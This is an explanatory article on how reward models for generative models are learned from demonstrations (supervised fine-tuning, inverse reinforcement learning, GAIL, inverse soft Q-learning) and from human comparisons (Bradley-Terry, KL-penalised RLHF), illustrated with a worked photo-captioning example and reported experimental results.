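# Learning rewards from demonstrations and from human preferences in training generative models

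## Captions, rewards and two kinds of human data

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other material in response to an input. Examples include the language models behind chat assistants and smaller models that write one-sentence captions for photographs. Developers first train such a model to imitate a large amount of existing material. Many then train it further to raise its reward, a numerical score that represents how good an output is. Nobody can write down a formula for that score for most kinds of writing, so developers learn it from people, who can write examples of good outputs or judge existing ones.

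Take a photograph of two children sitting on a porch with their backpacks. Here are three captions for it:

- A: "Two children sit on a porch with backpacks"
- B: "Two kids are sitting together"
- C: "Two children wait at a bus stop"

Caption A is correct and specific, B is correct and vague, and C is fluent and wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a captioning model writes only these three captions, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. This is the *starting model*, π0, before any reward training. The model being trained is the *policy*, π. It is a probability distribution over outputs for each input, so π(y|x) is the probability of caption y for photograph x.

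A *reward* r(x, y) is a number assigned to caption y for photograph x. A *reward model* is a function, in practice a neural network, fitted to human data so that it returns a reward for any caption, including captions no person has seen.

A *demonstration* is an output, written by a person or a stronger model, that serves as an example to follow. In captioning, the demonstrations are *reference captions*, the human-written captions that a dataset supplies with each image. A *comparison* records which of two outputs for the same input someone judged better. A *rating* is an absolute score for a single output, such as 6 out of 7. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists other kinds of human data, such as corrections and comments in ordinary language, but comparisons are the usual choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*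 (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that comparisons were easier for people to give than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people prefer.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation in these terms. The state is the input plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the state is the photograph plus "Two children" and the model picks "sit", the next state is always the photograph plus "Two children sit". The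 result of a robot's action is less certain, because a cup it reaches for may slip. Generation stops when the model picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

Captioning has no built-in reward, unlike a game of Go, which ends with a winner. When developers do supply a reward, they usually give it once, at the end. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and their reward model scored only complete summaries. Scoring only the complete text also suits captions. Captions A and C both begin "Two children", and those two words alone give no reason to reward or penalise either caption.

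Since the current state and the chosen token determine the next state, one can also treat a whole caption as a single choice. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the photograph and the tokens before it.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the model's own errors

The simplest use of demonstrations needs no reward. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) adjusts the policy to give high probability to each token of a demonstration, given the input and the demonstration's earlier tokens. For a demonstration y with tokens y₁, y₂, …, it maximises

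Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so SFT is maximum-likelihood estimation of whole captions. In robotics the same procedure is called behaviour cloning. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the policy reproduces the demonstrators' distribution. If seven in ten annotators would write something like B, the model would then write something like B seven times in ten.

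During SFT, the earlier tokens always come from a person, but when the trained model writes a caption, they come from the model itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. Once the model has written "Two children wait", "at a bus stop" is a natural ending whatever the photograph shows, and the model has had little practice in continuing from a bad start.

Researchers disagree about how much harm it does. A classic bound from robotics, which Sun and van der Schaar restate, gives the pessimistic case. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrators' states, the expected number of errors over T steps can grow as T²ε. If the learner can instead train on the states it reaches itself, with an expert supplying the right actions, the bound falls to Tε. For a ten-token caption and a one per cent error rate, the two bounds are 1 and 0.1 expected errors.

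The quadratic growth is only a worst case. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of length depends on the family of models being trained. If the family contains a model that matches the demonstrators exactly, maximum-likelihood training gives a guarantee on output quality that does not worsen with length. If it contains no such model, the gap between the trained model and the best one in the family can grow with length, and no training objective that only adds up per-token losses avoids this.

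Experiments disagree on whether language models accumulate errors when they continue their own text. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a language model trained on Wikipedia articles continue either human text or its own. Human openings barely helped. The ratio of the two quality scores stayed within about one per cent of 1, with no clear rise as the openings grew longer. Even when the researchers shuffled the words of the opening, quality fell by only 6 to 10 per cent, which suggests that such models can recover from a bad start. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that models trained this way do accumulate errors, and that perplexity, the usual measure of next-token accuracy on human text, does not measure this accumulation.

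Later tests on larger models suggest the effect is real, at least for long, exact tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record held, the worse the models did at turn 100, even though each step was scored regardless of whether the inherited total was right. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason at length before answering were not affected. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on long answers with a single correct form, and separated the effect of earlier mistakes on later errors from the effect of the answer's growing length.

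An error in a running sum carries into every later total, while a slightly odd sentence can still be continued in many acceptable ways, and this probably explains part of the disagreement. A ten-word caption also leaves little room for errors to accumulate, so exposure bias alone would be a weak reason to use a reward for captioning.

### Why want a reward at all

A better reason is that likelihood does not distinguish between kinds of error. Stiennon and colleagues complain that maximum likelihood penalises an invented fact no more than an unusual choice among synonyms. In the porch photograph example, if A is the demonstration, the starting model's loss on it is −log 0.2, about 1.61, whether the other 0.8 of probability is on the vague caption (B) or the false one (C). A reward can score B well above C. Stiennon and colleagues also object that SFT pushes the model to imitate every demonstration,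 including careless ones.

A reward model can also score captions that no demonstrator wrote. This allows *best-of-N*, which means sampling N captions and keeping the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. It also allows training on the model's own outputs, so the model practises continuing captions that it began itself. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) grant in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* that reinforcement learning fixes the mismatch between training and generation in this way, but only with a reliable reward, which many open-ended tasks lack. In their experiments, a small model trained on programming problems, with an automatic checker as the reward, solved more problems but became worse at predicting the reference solutions.

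A serious objection to training with a reward model is that it contains no information about people's wishes beyond what was already in its data, and sampling from the policy adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when the data are comparisons, fitting a reward and then optimising it produces the same policy as fitting the policy to the data directly, under idealised conditions and if the reward models and policies are equally expressive. In the paper's summarisation experiments, however, the summaries produced by training with a reward model won more often when judged by GPT-4o, even though both methods used the same comparisons, starting checkpoint and optimiser.

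Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. They doubt the argument about learning to recover from mistakes, since a language model ordinarily cannot go back and delete a token. The best-supported explanation was that judging is simpler than writing. A simple judge takes less data to learn, and it narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple judge. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries nearly as well as one the size of the policy. Captioning seems to fit this explanation, since it is easier to see that a photograph contains no bus stop than to write a good caption for it. However, Swamy and colleagues used comparisons in their experiments and extend the argument to demonstrations only by analogy.

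### Reward with a KL penalty

Maximising the expected value of a reward r produces a policy that writes only the highest-scoring caption. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse does not depend on a faulty reward. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly, plain maximisation would put all the probability on the top output, or split it among outputs tied for the top. They concede that one might want only the single best output for a task such as translation, but nobody would want that for a poem.

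The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the starting model. For each input x, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π0).

The first term is the average reward of captions y drawn from the policy. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over captions drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours captions that are unlikely under the starting model. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

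This problem has an exact solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Treat each π(y|x) as a free variable, add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative to zero:

r(x, y) − β · (log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)] + 1) − λ = 0.

Solving for π(y|x) and gathering everything that does not depend on y into one constant leaves

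π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each caption by a factor that rises exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With illustrative rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, the three captions come out as follows.

| β | A (specific) | B (vague) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
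| 10 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 | almost 0 |

At β = 1 the objective is 0.90 for the unchanged starting model, 0.39 for a policy that always writes A, and 1.14 for the mixture in the table. Always writing A gets the most reward, but the penalty for diverging from the starting model outweighs the gain. Only differences in reward affect which policy is best, so adding 5 to all three scores would not change the result. A caption with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, however high its reward.

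Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with π0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, training can fail either because the reward describes the wrong target or because the algorithm does not reach the target described. Stiennon and colleagues give two practical reasons for the penalty. It is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and to keep its outputs similar to the reward model's training data, because a learned r is only an estimate and is least reliable on outputs unlike that data.

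The formula takes the reward r as given, but researchers have proposed learning it from demonstrations or from human preferences. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of inferring a reward from observed good behaviour, and found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead fitted a reward to people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. With about an hour of this feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can recognise but would struggle to demonstrate. Anyone training a model to write captions or poems therefore has to decide whether to ask people to write outputs, judge them, or do some of each. The learned reward should improve the outputs while leaving room for the many different ones that would be acceptable.

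## The case for learning rewards from demonstrations

For many kinds of writing, good examples already exist in large numbers. Photograph datasets come with reference captions, newspapers have archives of headlines, and companies keep years of replies to customers. A developer who can learn a reward from this material does not have to recruit raters or write instructions for them. The examples can also stay private. A hospital could use its own files to train a model to draft discharge letters, without sending patients' records to outside raters.

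Those who favour demonstrations also think that demonstrations reveal preferences. Someone who captions a photograph "Two children sit on a porch with backpacks" has chosen that caption over every other. The usual way to learn from preferences, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), fits a reward model to human comparisons and trains the policy to score well on it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, point out that RLHF normally needs demonstrations too, for an initial round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and ask whether the reward could be learned from the demonstrations alone.

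Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes limited use of demonstrations. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, observe that SFT teaches a model to reproduce the examples but gives developers no explicit objective to inspect or reuse. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a policy trained on an inferred reward can depart from the demonstrations and still follow the intent behind them.

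Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the same argument about driving. Copying an expert's path down a motorway would not work because the traffic is different each time. Writing down a reward is also hard. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could state exactly how to weigh speed against following distance, lane changes and other factors. People instead teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating.

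A reward learned from demonstrations adds no information to them, so the case for learning one has to be that it generalises better than direct imitation. Whether it does depends on how one infers the reward.

### Matching the expert's averages

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, so IRL needs a further rule for choosing among rewards.

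Abbeel and Ng found a way to learn from an expert without knowing the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ, with unknown weights w. The average reward of a policy is then w·μ, where μ is the list of its average feature values. If the learner's feature averages are within a distance ε of the expert's, its average reward is also within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are, as long as w has length at most 1.

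Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats the following steps:

1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin.
2. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
3. Otherwise train a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights, measure its average features, and add it to the collection.

At the end, a person picks one of the policies, or the learner mixes them at random so that the averages match. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. But every round requires a full run of reinforcement learning, which would take a lot of compute with a language model. If the features don't fully capture the true reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to what they miss.

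For the porch photograph, suppose 60 per cent of the references are the specific caption A, 40 per cent are the vague caption B, and none are the false caption C. Count two features of each caption: the things it names that are in the photograph, and the things it names that are not. Caption A scores 3 and 0 (children, porch, backpacks), B scores 1 and 0, and C, with its invented bus stop, scores 1 and 1. The references average 2.2 and 0, while the starting model averages 1.4 and 0.3, so matching the expert means raising the first average and lowering the second.

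### Maximum entropy

Many different policies can have the same feature averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads its probability as evenly as the averages allow. This avoids adding preferences that the demonstrations do not support. The answer has a simple form. For a sequence of decisions ζ with features f(ζ) and weights θ,

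P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Sequences with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. Finding θ turns out to be the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations under this formula. The gradient is the average features of the demonstrations minus the average features of the model's own sequences, and it reaches zero when the two match.

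The distribution covers whole sequences, which matters when some first steps lead to more possible sequences than others. If a driver can take one direct road, or another road that later forks in two, and all three routes are equally good, Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. An earlier kind of model, which splits probability at each junction according to the best reward each option can lead to, gives the direct road one half and the other two routes one quarter each.

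Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on Pittsburgh taxis. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers, described each route by 22 features such as road type and number of left turns, and predicted 7,403 held-out trips. The most likely route under the maximum-entropy model overlapped with the driver's route for 78.8 per cent of the distance. The overlap was 77.7 per cent at best for the junction-by-junction model, 75.3 per cent for an earlier margin-based method, and 72.4 per cent for choosing the fastest route. The gain over the closest alternative was modest, on a problem with well-chosen features and a known road map.

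### The porch photograph with β = 1

Zeng and colleagues carry this idea over to language models. They replace the even spread of probability with closeness to the starting model π0, so the policy for a given reward is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1, that is, π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)). They then look for the reward whose optimal policy gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. With reward parameters θ, the gradient is

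E[∇r(x, y)] over the demonstrations − E[∇r(x, y)] over the policy's samples.

If each caption has its own reward, this is the caption's share of the references minus its probability under the policy. All three rewards start at zero, so the policy initially equals the starting model.

| | A (specific) | B (vague) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| share of references | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| starting policy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
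| first gradient | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| policy after a step of size 1 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| second gradient | +0.29 | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| reward at the optimum | 1.10 | −0.22 | unbounded below |

The gradient is zero only when the policy matches the references. Substituting the references' distribution, p_demo, for π in the formula gives r = ln(p_demo/π0), up to a constant. This is ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 for A and ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for B. No finite reward is low enough for C, because the policy would still generate it occasionally.

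Caption B is acceptable, but it gets a negative reward because people write it 40 per cent of the time and the starting model writes it 50 per cent of the time, so training has to make it rarer. The learned reward is a correction to that one starting model. If a developer reused it on a model that starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for the three captions, the new policy would write B only 5 per cent of the time, instead of 40 per cent.

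In this example, the best policy writes A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and a perfectly fitted SFT model would do the same. Any advantage of learning a reward must therefore come from imperfect fits and limited data. The two features from the previous example suggest how it might arise. With them, the first gradient is +0.8 for each thing correctly named and −0.3 for each thing invented, and these weights apply to every photograph in the dataset. The reward has started to penalise inventing things, which is simpler to learn than how to write a caption. SFT also generalises between photographs, so only experiments can show which method generalises better.

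### A discriminator in place of a formula

Choosing features by hand is hard for text. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's outputs. The discriminator estimates the probability D that its input is a demonstration. The policy trains to raise D for its own outputs, then the discriminator trains again on the new outputs, and the cycle repeats.

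Given equal numbers of reference and policy captions, a perfect discriminator outputs D = p_demo/(p_demo + π). In the porch example, D is 0.75 for A, 0.44 for B and 0 for C. Using log D as the reward pushes the policy towards A and away from C. Once the policy matches the distribution of the references, D is 0.5 for every caption in that distribution, so they all get the same reward. A real discriminator may respond to something other than quality, such as length or punctuation.

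Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, aims to learn a reward that can be used after training. It builds the policy's probability into the discriminator, so that the rest of the discriminator can serve as that reward. The policy maximises log D − log(1 − D), which equals ln(p_demo/π) for a perfect discriminator.

The choice of reward determines which distance between the two distributions the policy minimises. Sun and van der Schaar list AIRL as minimising KL(policy‖demonstrator), often called the reverse KL, and GAIL as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. SFT minimises KL(demonstrator‖policy), often called the forward KL. In the porch example, the starting model has a forward KL of 0.57, but its reverse KL is infinite because it sometimes writes C and people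 never do. A policy that always writes A has a reverse KL of only 0.51, but its forward KL is infinite because it never writes B. Roughly, the forward KL used by SFT penalises a model for leaving out things that people write, and the reverse KL used by AIRL penalises it for writing things that people do not, and a captioning model should ideally avoid both errors.

Discriminators are useful in practice when only examples are available. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes GAD, a method that trains a model to imitate a proprietary one using only its outputs, without access to its token probabilities. The paper's own method combines an automatic check that rewards correct answers with a discriminator that rewards closeness to human examples.

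### Inverse soft Q-learning

Training two networks against each other is often unstable, so inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn) trains only one. The network learns Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after choosing token a in state s, including a bonus for randomness in later choices. The value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all possible tokens, and the best policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). A language model already computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities in the same way. Treating these scores as Q gives a reward for each token, r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards.

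Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the method so that its relation to SFT is plain. Their objective, which training minimises over the tokens of the demonstrations, is

−log π(a|s) + λ · (V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′))².

The first term is the SFT loss. The second is a *temporal-difference* term, which is small when the log-probability of each token matches the change in the value V from one state to the next. Adding the same amount to all of a model's scores at one position leaves its probabilities unchanged, so SFT alone does not determine V. The second term makes V at each position depend on what follows, which links the choice of one token to the rest of the sentence. Setting λ to zero reduces the method to SFT. The method can run offline, using only the demonstrations and no samples from the policy.

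The names of the distances vary between papers. Wulfmeier and colleagues use "reverse KL" for KL(demonstrator‖policy), which most authors call forward KL. They split it into the usual likelihood term and a term for how closely the states the policy reaches match those the demonstrators reach. The squared term in their final objective comes from a different distance, the χ²-divergence.

### The main test on language models

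Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SFT, GAIL and offline inverse soft Q-learning on two families of models, T5 and PaLM2. They trained three sizes of T5, from about 250 million to 3 billion parameters, on one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSUM) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). For PaLM2, they trained the small "Gecko" version on GSM8K, summaries of Reddit posts (TLDR) and 285 million examples of English-to-German translation (WMT22). They measured quality by accuracy on the mathematics problems and by ROUGE or BLEU on the other tasks. Both of these metrics count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference. To measure diversity, they used Self-BLEU, the overlap among a model's own outputs, where a lower score means more variety.

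On T5, inverse soft Q-learning gave small gains in quality, clearest in mathematics, and larger gains in diversity. The obvious alternative, adding an entropy bonus to SFT, worked much worse. Quality fell sharply as the bonus grew, and on XSUM a weight of 0.1 ruined the larger model. On PaLM2, inverse soft Q-learning did better than SFT on all three tasks when the models sampled at low temperature (with little randomness). In translation, offline inverse soft Q-learning scored between 33.7 and 35.7 BLEU on the test set for every value of λ from 0.05 to 1, compared with 32.3 for SFT, so the gain does not depend on careful tuning of λ.

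Dataset size also mattered. On small subsets of XSUM, SFT overfitted and its scores declined during training, while inverse soft Q-learning's scores held steady. The gains were larger with fewer demonstrations and with longer outputs. The result for output length is less encouraging for captions, which are short.

GAIL was much harder to use. On T5 it had to start from a model that had already gone through SFT, and on XSUM it also needed the SFT loss during training to work well. On PaLM2 it was very difficult to stabilise. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that in text generation, the policy controls when the output ends. It can therefore raise its total reward by stopping immediately when the discriminator's rewards are negative and by continuing when they are positive. Without the SFT loss, it often continued to the maximum length.

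Sampling from the policy during training, the supposed advantage of reinforcement learning, added little to task scores. An online version of inverse soft Q-learning brought almost no gain in accuracy on GSM8K, though it improved diversity considerably. A toy maze illustrates the likely reason. Online training succeeded over 11 per cent more often than offline training when the learner could return to the path after a wrong turn, but the difference was within the margin of error when it could not. A language model cannot return either, which supports the doubt that Swamy and colleagues raised about learning to recover from mistakes.

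Sampling also takes time. For the smallest T5, one SFT update took 189 milliseconds, one offline update of inverse soft Q-learning took 196, and generating a batch of samples took another 443. The offline method is therefore nearly as fast as SFT at that size, but its updates take about a third longer than SFT's on the largest T5.

The researchers then tested whether the extracted reward could be used to judge the quality of the model's complete outputs. They ranked the outputs by reward and by each task's own metric, then measured the rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

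| Task | Metric | Inverse soft Q-learning | Likelihood (SFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR | ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| WMT22 | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | correct answer, with calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The figures are for the online version, and the researchers found that online data was important for consistent correlations. So the model's own samples did little for the policy's task scores but improved the learned reward, probably because learning a reward requires examples of bad outputs as well as good ones. The figure for mathematics may be low because accuracy depends only on the final number, whereas the reward is summed over every token of the working.

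ROUGE-1 measures words shared with a reference summary, and the reward was itself learned from reference summaries, so the 0.64 correlation shows only that the reward can recognise outputs that resemble the references. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not test whether people would prefer those outputs. The diversity results also call for caution. Self-BLEU measures differences in wording, so a model would score as more diverse for alternating between captions A and C. The researchers say that such measures are a limited guide to whether the added variety helps in later training.

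*Beyond Imitation* (2025) also casts doubt on the comparison with SFT. It shows that, for token-by-token generation without discounting, the SFT objective is equivalent to a form of inverse soft Q-learning, so an SFT model would contain a reward for every token. Raw log-probabilities are a poor measure of this reward because they are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total. The paper instead measures the reward relative to an earlier checkpoint from the same training run, much as ln(p_demo/π0) measures the references against the starting model. If this is right, the correlations for likelihood are near zero partly because likelihood measures the reward poorly, and SFT would have recorded the information in the demonstrations but not fully used it.

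### Rewards that train a new policy

A reward learned from demonstrations is of little value unless it improves a model that has already had SFT on the same examples. Zeng and colleagues tested whether it does. Their method trains a reward model to score each demonstration above the current policy's output for the same input, as if a rater had chosen the demonstration. It then trains the policy on the new reward model and repeats both steps.

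The experiment on summarizing Reddit posts used 10,000 demonstrations and a policy with 1 billion parameters. In comparisons with summaries from the model that wrote the demonstrations, GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries 24 per cent of the time after SFT and 33 per cent after further training with the learned reward. The reward model also became better at predicting unseen human comparisons. However, the demonstrations came from a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had itself gone through RLHF with human preferences. The experiment shows that one can recover preferences from such a model's outputs, but it leaves open whether ordinary human writing reveals them as clearly.

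A second experiment used conversations from the public UltraChat dataset and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone SFT. Two rounds raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 5.37 to 6.60. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, average accuracy rose from 56 to 70 per cent. Accuracy rose from 37 to 80 per cent on ordinary chat but fell from 62 to 49 per cent, roughly chance, on safety questions. A plausible reason is that the helpful conversations used to learn the reward contain few examples of when to refuse.

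Adversarial methods have also become more workable. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts AIRL to written-out reasoning on school mathematics, general knowledge and medical questions. Training on the learned reward beat SFT in most settings tested. Using the reward to choose among several answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and it located faulty reasoning steps with up to 86.1 per cent accuracy. The tests included GSM8K, so the weak correlation that Wulfmeier and colleagues found on that benchmark does not reflect a general limit on what models can learn about mathematics from demonstrations.

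Wiliński and colleagues went back to features closer to Abbeel and Ng's hand-chosen ones. Their discriminator's only inputs are eight properties of an answer: its length, the topics it covers, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness that another language model assigns. It learns from demonstrations how to weigh these properties, and they retrain it as the policy changes. The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters.

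An AI judge preferred the SFT model's answers to the original model's in 79.0 per cent of decided cases. Training on the learned reward after SFT, with no further SFT, raised this to 85.8 per cent. Without SFT first, the learned reward reached only 72.1 per cent, so it worked better as an addition to SFT than as a substitute. With 500 demonstrations, SFT alone reached 57.9 per cent, and the learned reward did better both after SFT (65.5 per cent) and in place of it (64.6 per cent). This fits Wulfmeier and colleagues' finding that IRL helps most when examples are scarce, which somewhat weakens the argument from plentiful data.

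The helpfulness and harmlessness scores bring in another model's judgement, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to demonstrations. To test this, Wiliński and colleagues trained a policy to maximise those two scores directly. On Qwen after SFT, this gave 73.8 per cent, worse than SFT alone, so learning the weights from demonstrations helped there. On a second model, Gemma 3-4B, the learned reward improved on SFT, from 50.1 to 61.8 per cent, but maximising the scores directly did better still, at 75.9 per cent.

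## The case for learning rewards from comparisons

Judging an output is often easier than producing a good one, as the false bus stop in caption C illustrates. Christiano and colleagues relied on this for the backflip, since people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. They also wanted non-experts to be able to teach such behaviour. Stiennon and colleagues expect learned rewards to suit tasks where demonstrating the task well takes great skill or a long time.

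Comparisons also separate how good an output is from how common it is, whereas SFT trains a model to match human writing, including its mistakes. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about the misconception but not state it as fact in half of its answers. Similarly, a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes but write code as the best programmers do, even if such code is rare in its training data.

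Raters also see the model's own output. Suppose the policy generates a fourth caption, D: "A pair of young friends rest on the front steps, schoolbags beside them". A discriminator trained on reference captions could learn to mark D down along with C because no annotator wrote anything like it, whereas a rater can approve of D and reject C.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison records only which output won, so turning it into a reward requires a model of how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each caption y a positive strength s(y) and assumes that the odds of y₁ beating y₂ are s(y₁)/s(y₂). Since strengths are positive, one can write s(y) = exp(r(x, y)), where the reward r can be any number. If P is the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂, then

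P/(1 − P) = exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Solving for P gives

P = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work in the same way: the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human reference summaries in their dataset scored zero on average.

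Fitting the reward means choosing the r that makes the recorded judgements most probable. If raters judge independently, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all comparisons, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

A reward model that gives both captions the same score has a loss of 0.69 on that pair. If it scores the winner 3 points higher, the loss is 0.05, and if it scores the loser 3 points higher, the loss is 3.05. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong. The reward model is usually a copy of the model after SFT, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

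### The porch photograph with comparisons

Suppose raters prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time and B to C 90 per cent of the time. For 100 judgements of A against B, the loss is −80 log σ(d) − 20 log σ(−d), where d is A's reward minus B's. The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.8, so d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Likewise, B's reward minus C's is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.20.

The gaps add up, so A is ln 36, or about 3.58, above C. The model predicts that A would beat C 36 times out of 37 (97.3 per cent), even though no rater has compared them. A limited number of comparisons can therefore place a very large number of outputs on one scale. This assumes that people's judgements fit a single scale, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled preference at all.

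The KL-penalised optimum is π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With C's reward set to zero and β = 1, this formula multiplies the starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 by 36, 9 and 1, giving 7.2, 4.5 and 0.3, which add up to 12. At β = 0.5, the multipliers are squared.

| | A (specific) | B (vague) | C (wrong) | Effective number of captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 2.8 |
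| β = 1 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 2.2 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.864 | 0.135 | 0.001 | 1.5 |

The last column measures variety. It is the number of equally likely captions that would have the same entropy as the policy.

At β = 1, false captions fall from 30 per cent of the output to 2.5 per cent, and the policy still writes both acceptable captions often. Halving β cuts false captions by another 2.4 percentage points, but it also cuts caption B, which is vague but true, by 24 points. The formula only magnifies differences in reward and has no threshold between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, so lowering β also makes acceptable but second-best outputs rarer.

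Training can preserve variety among equally good outputs. If raters split evenly between A and D, the two captions have the same reward, although they share hardly any words. The formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. In practice, a reward model will almost never score them exactly equally. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the difference between their rewards changes their ratio by a factor of 2.7, so a low β can destroy variety that the raters wanted to keep.

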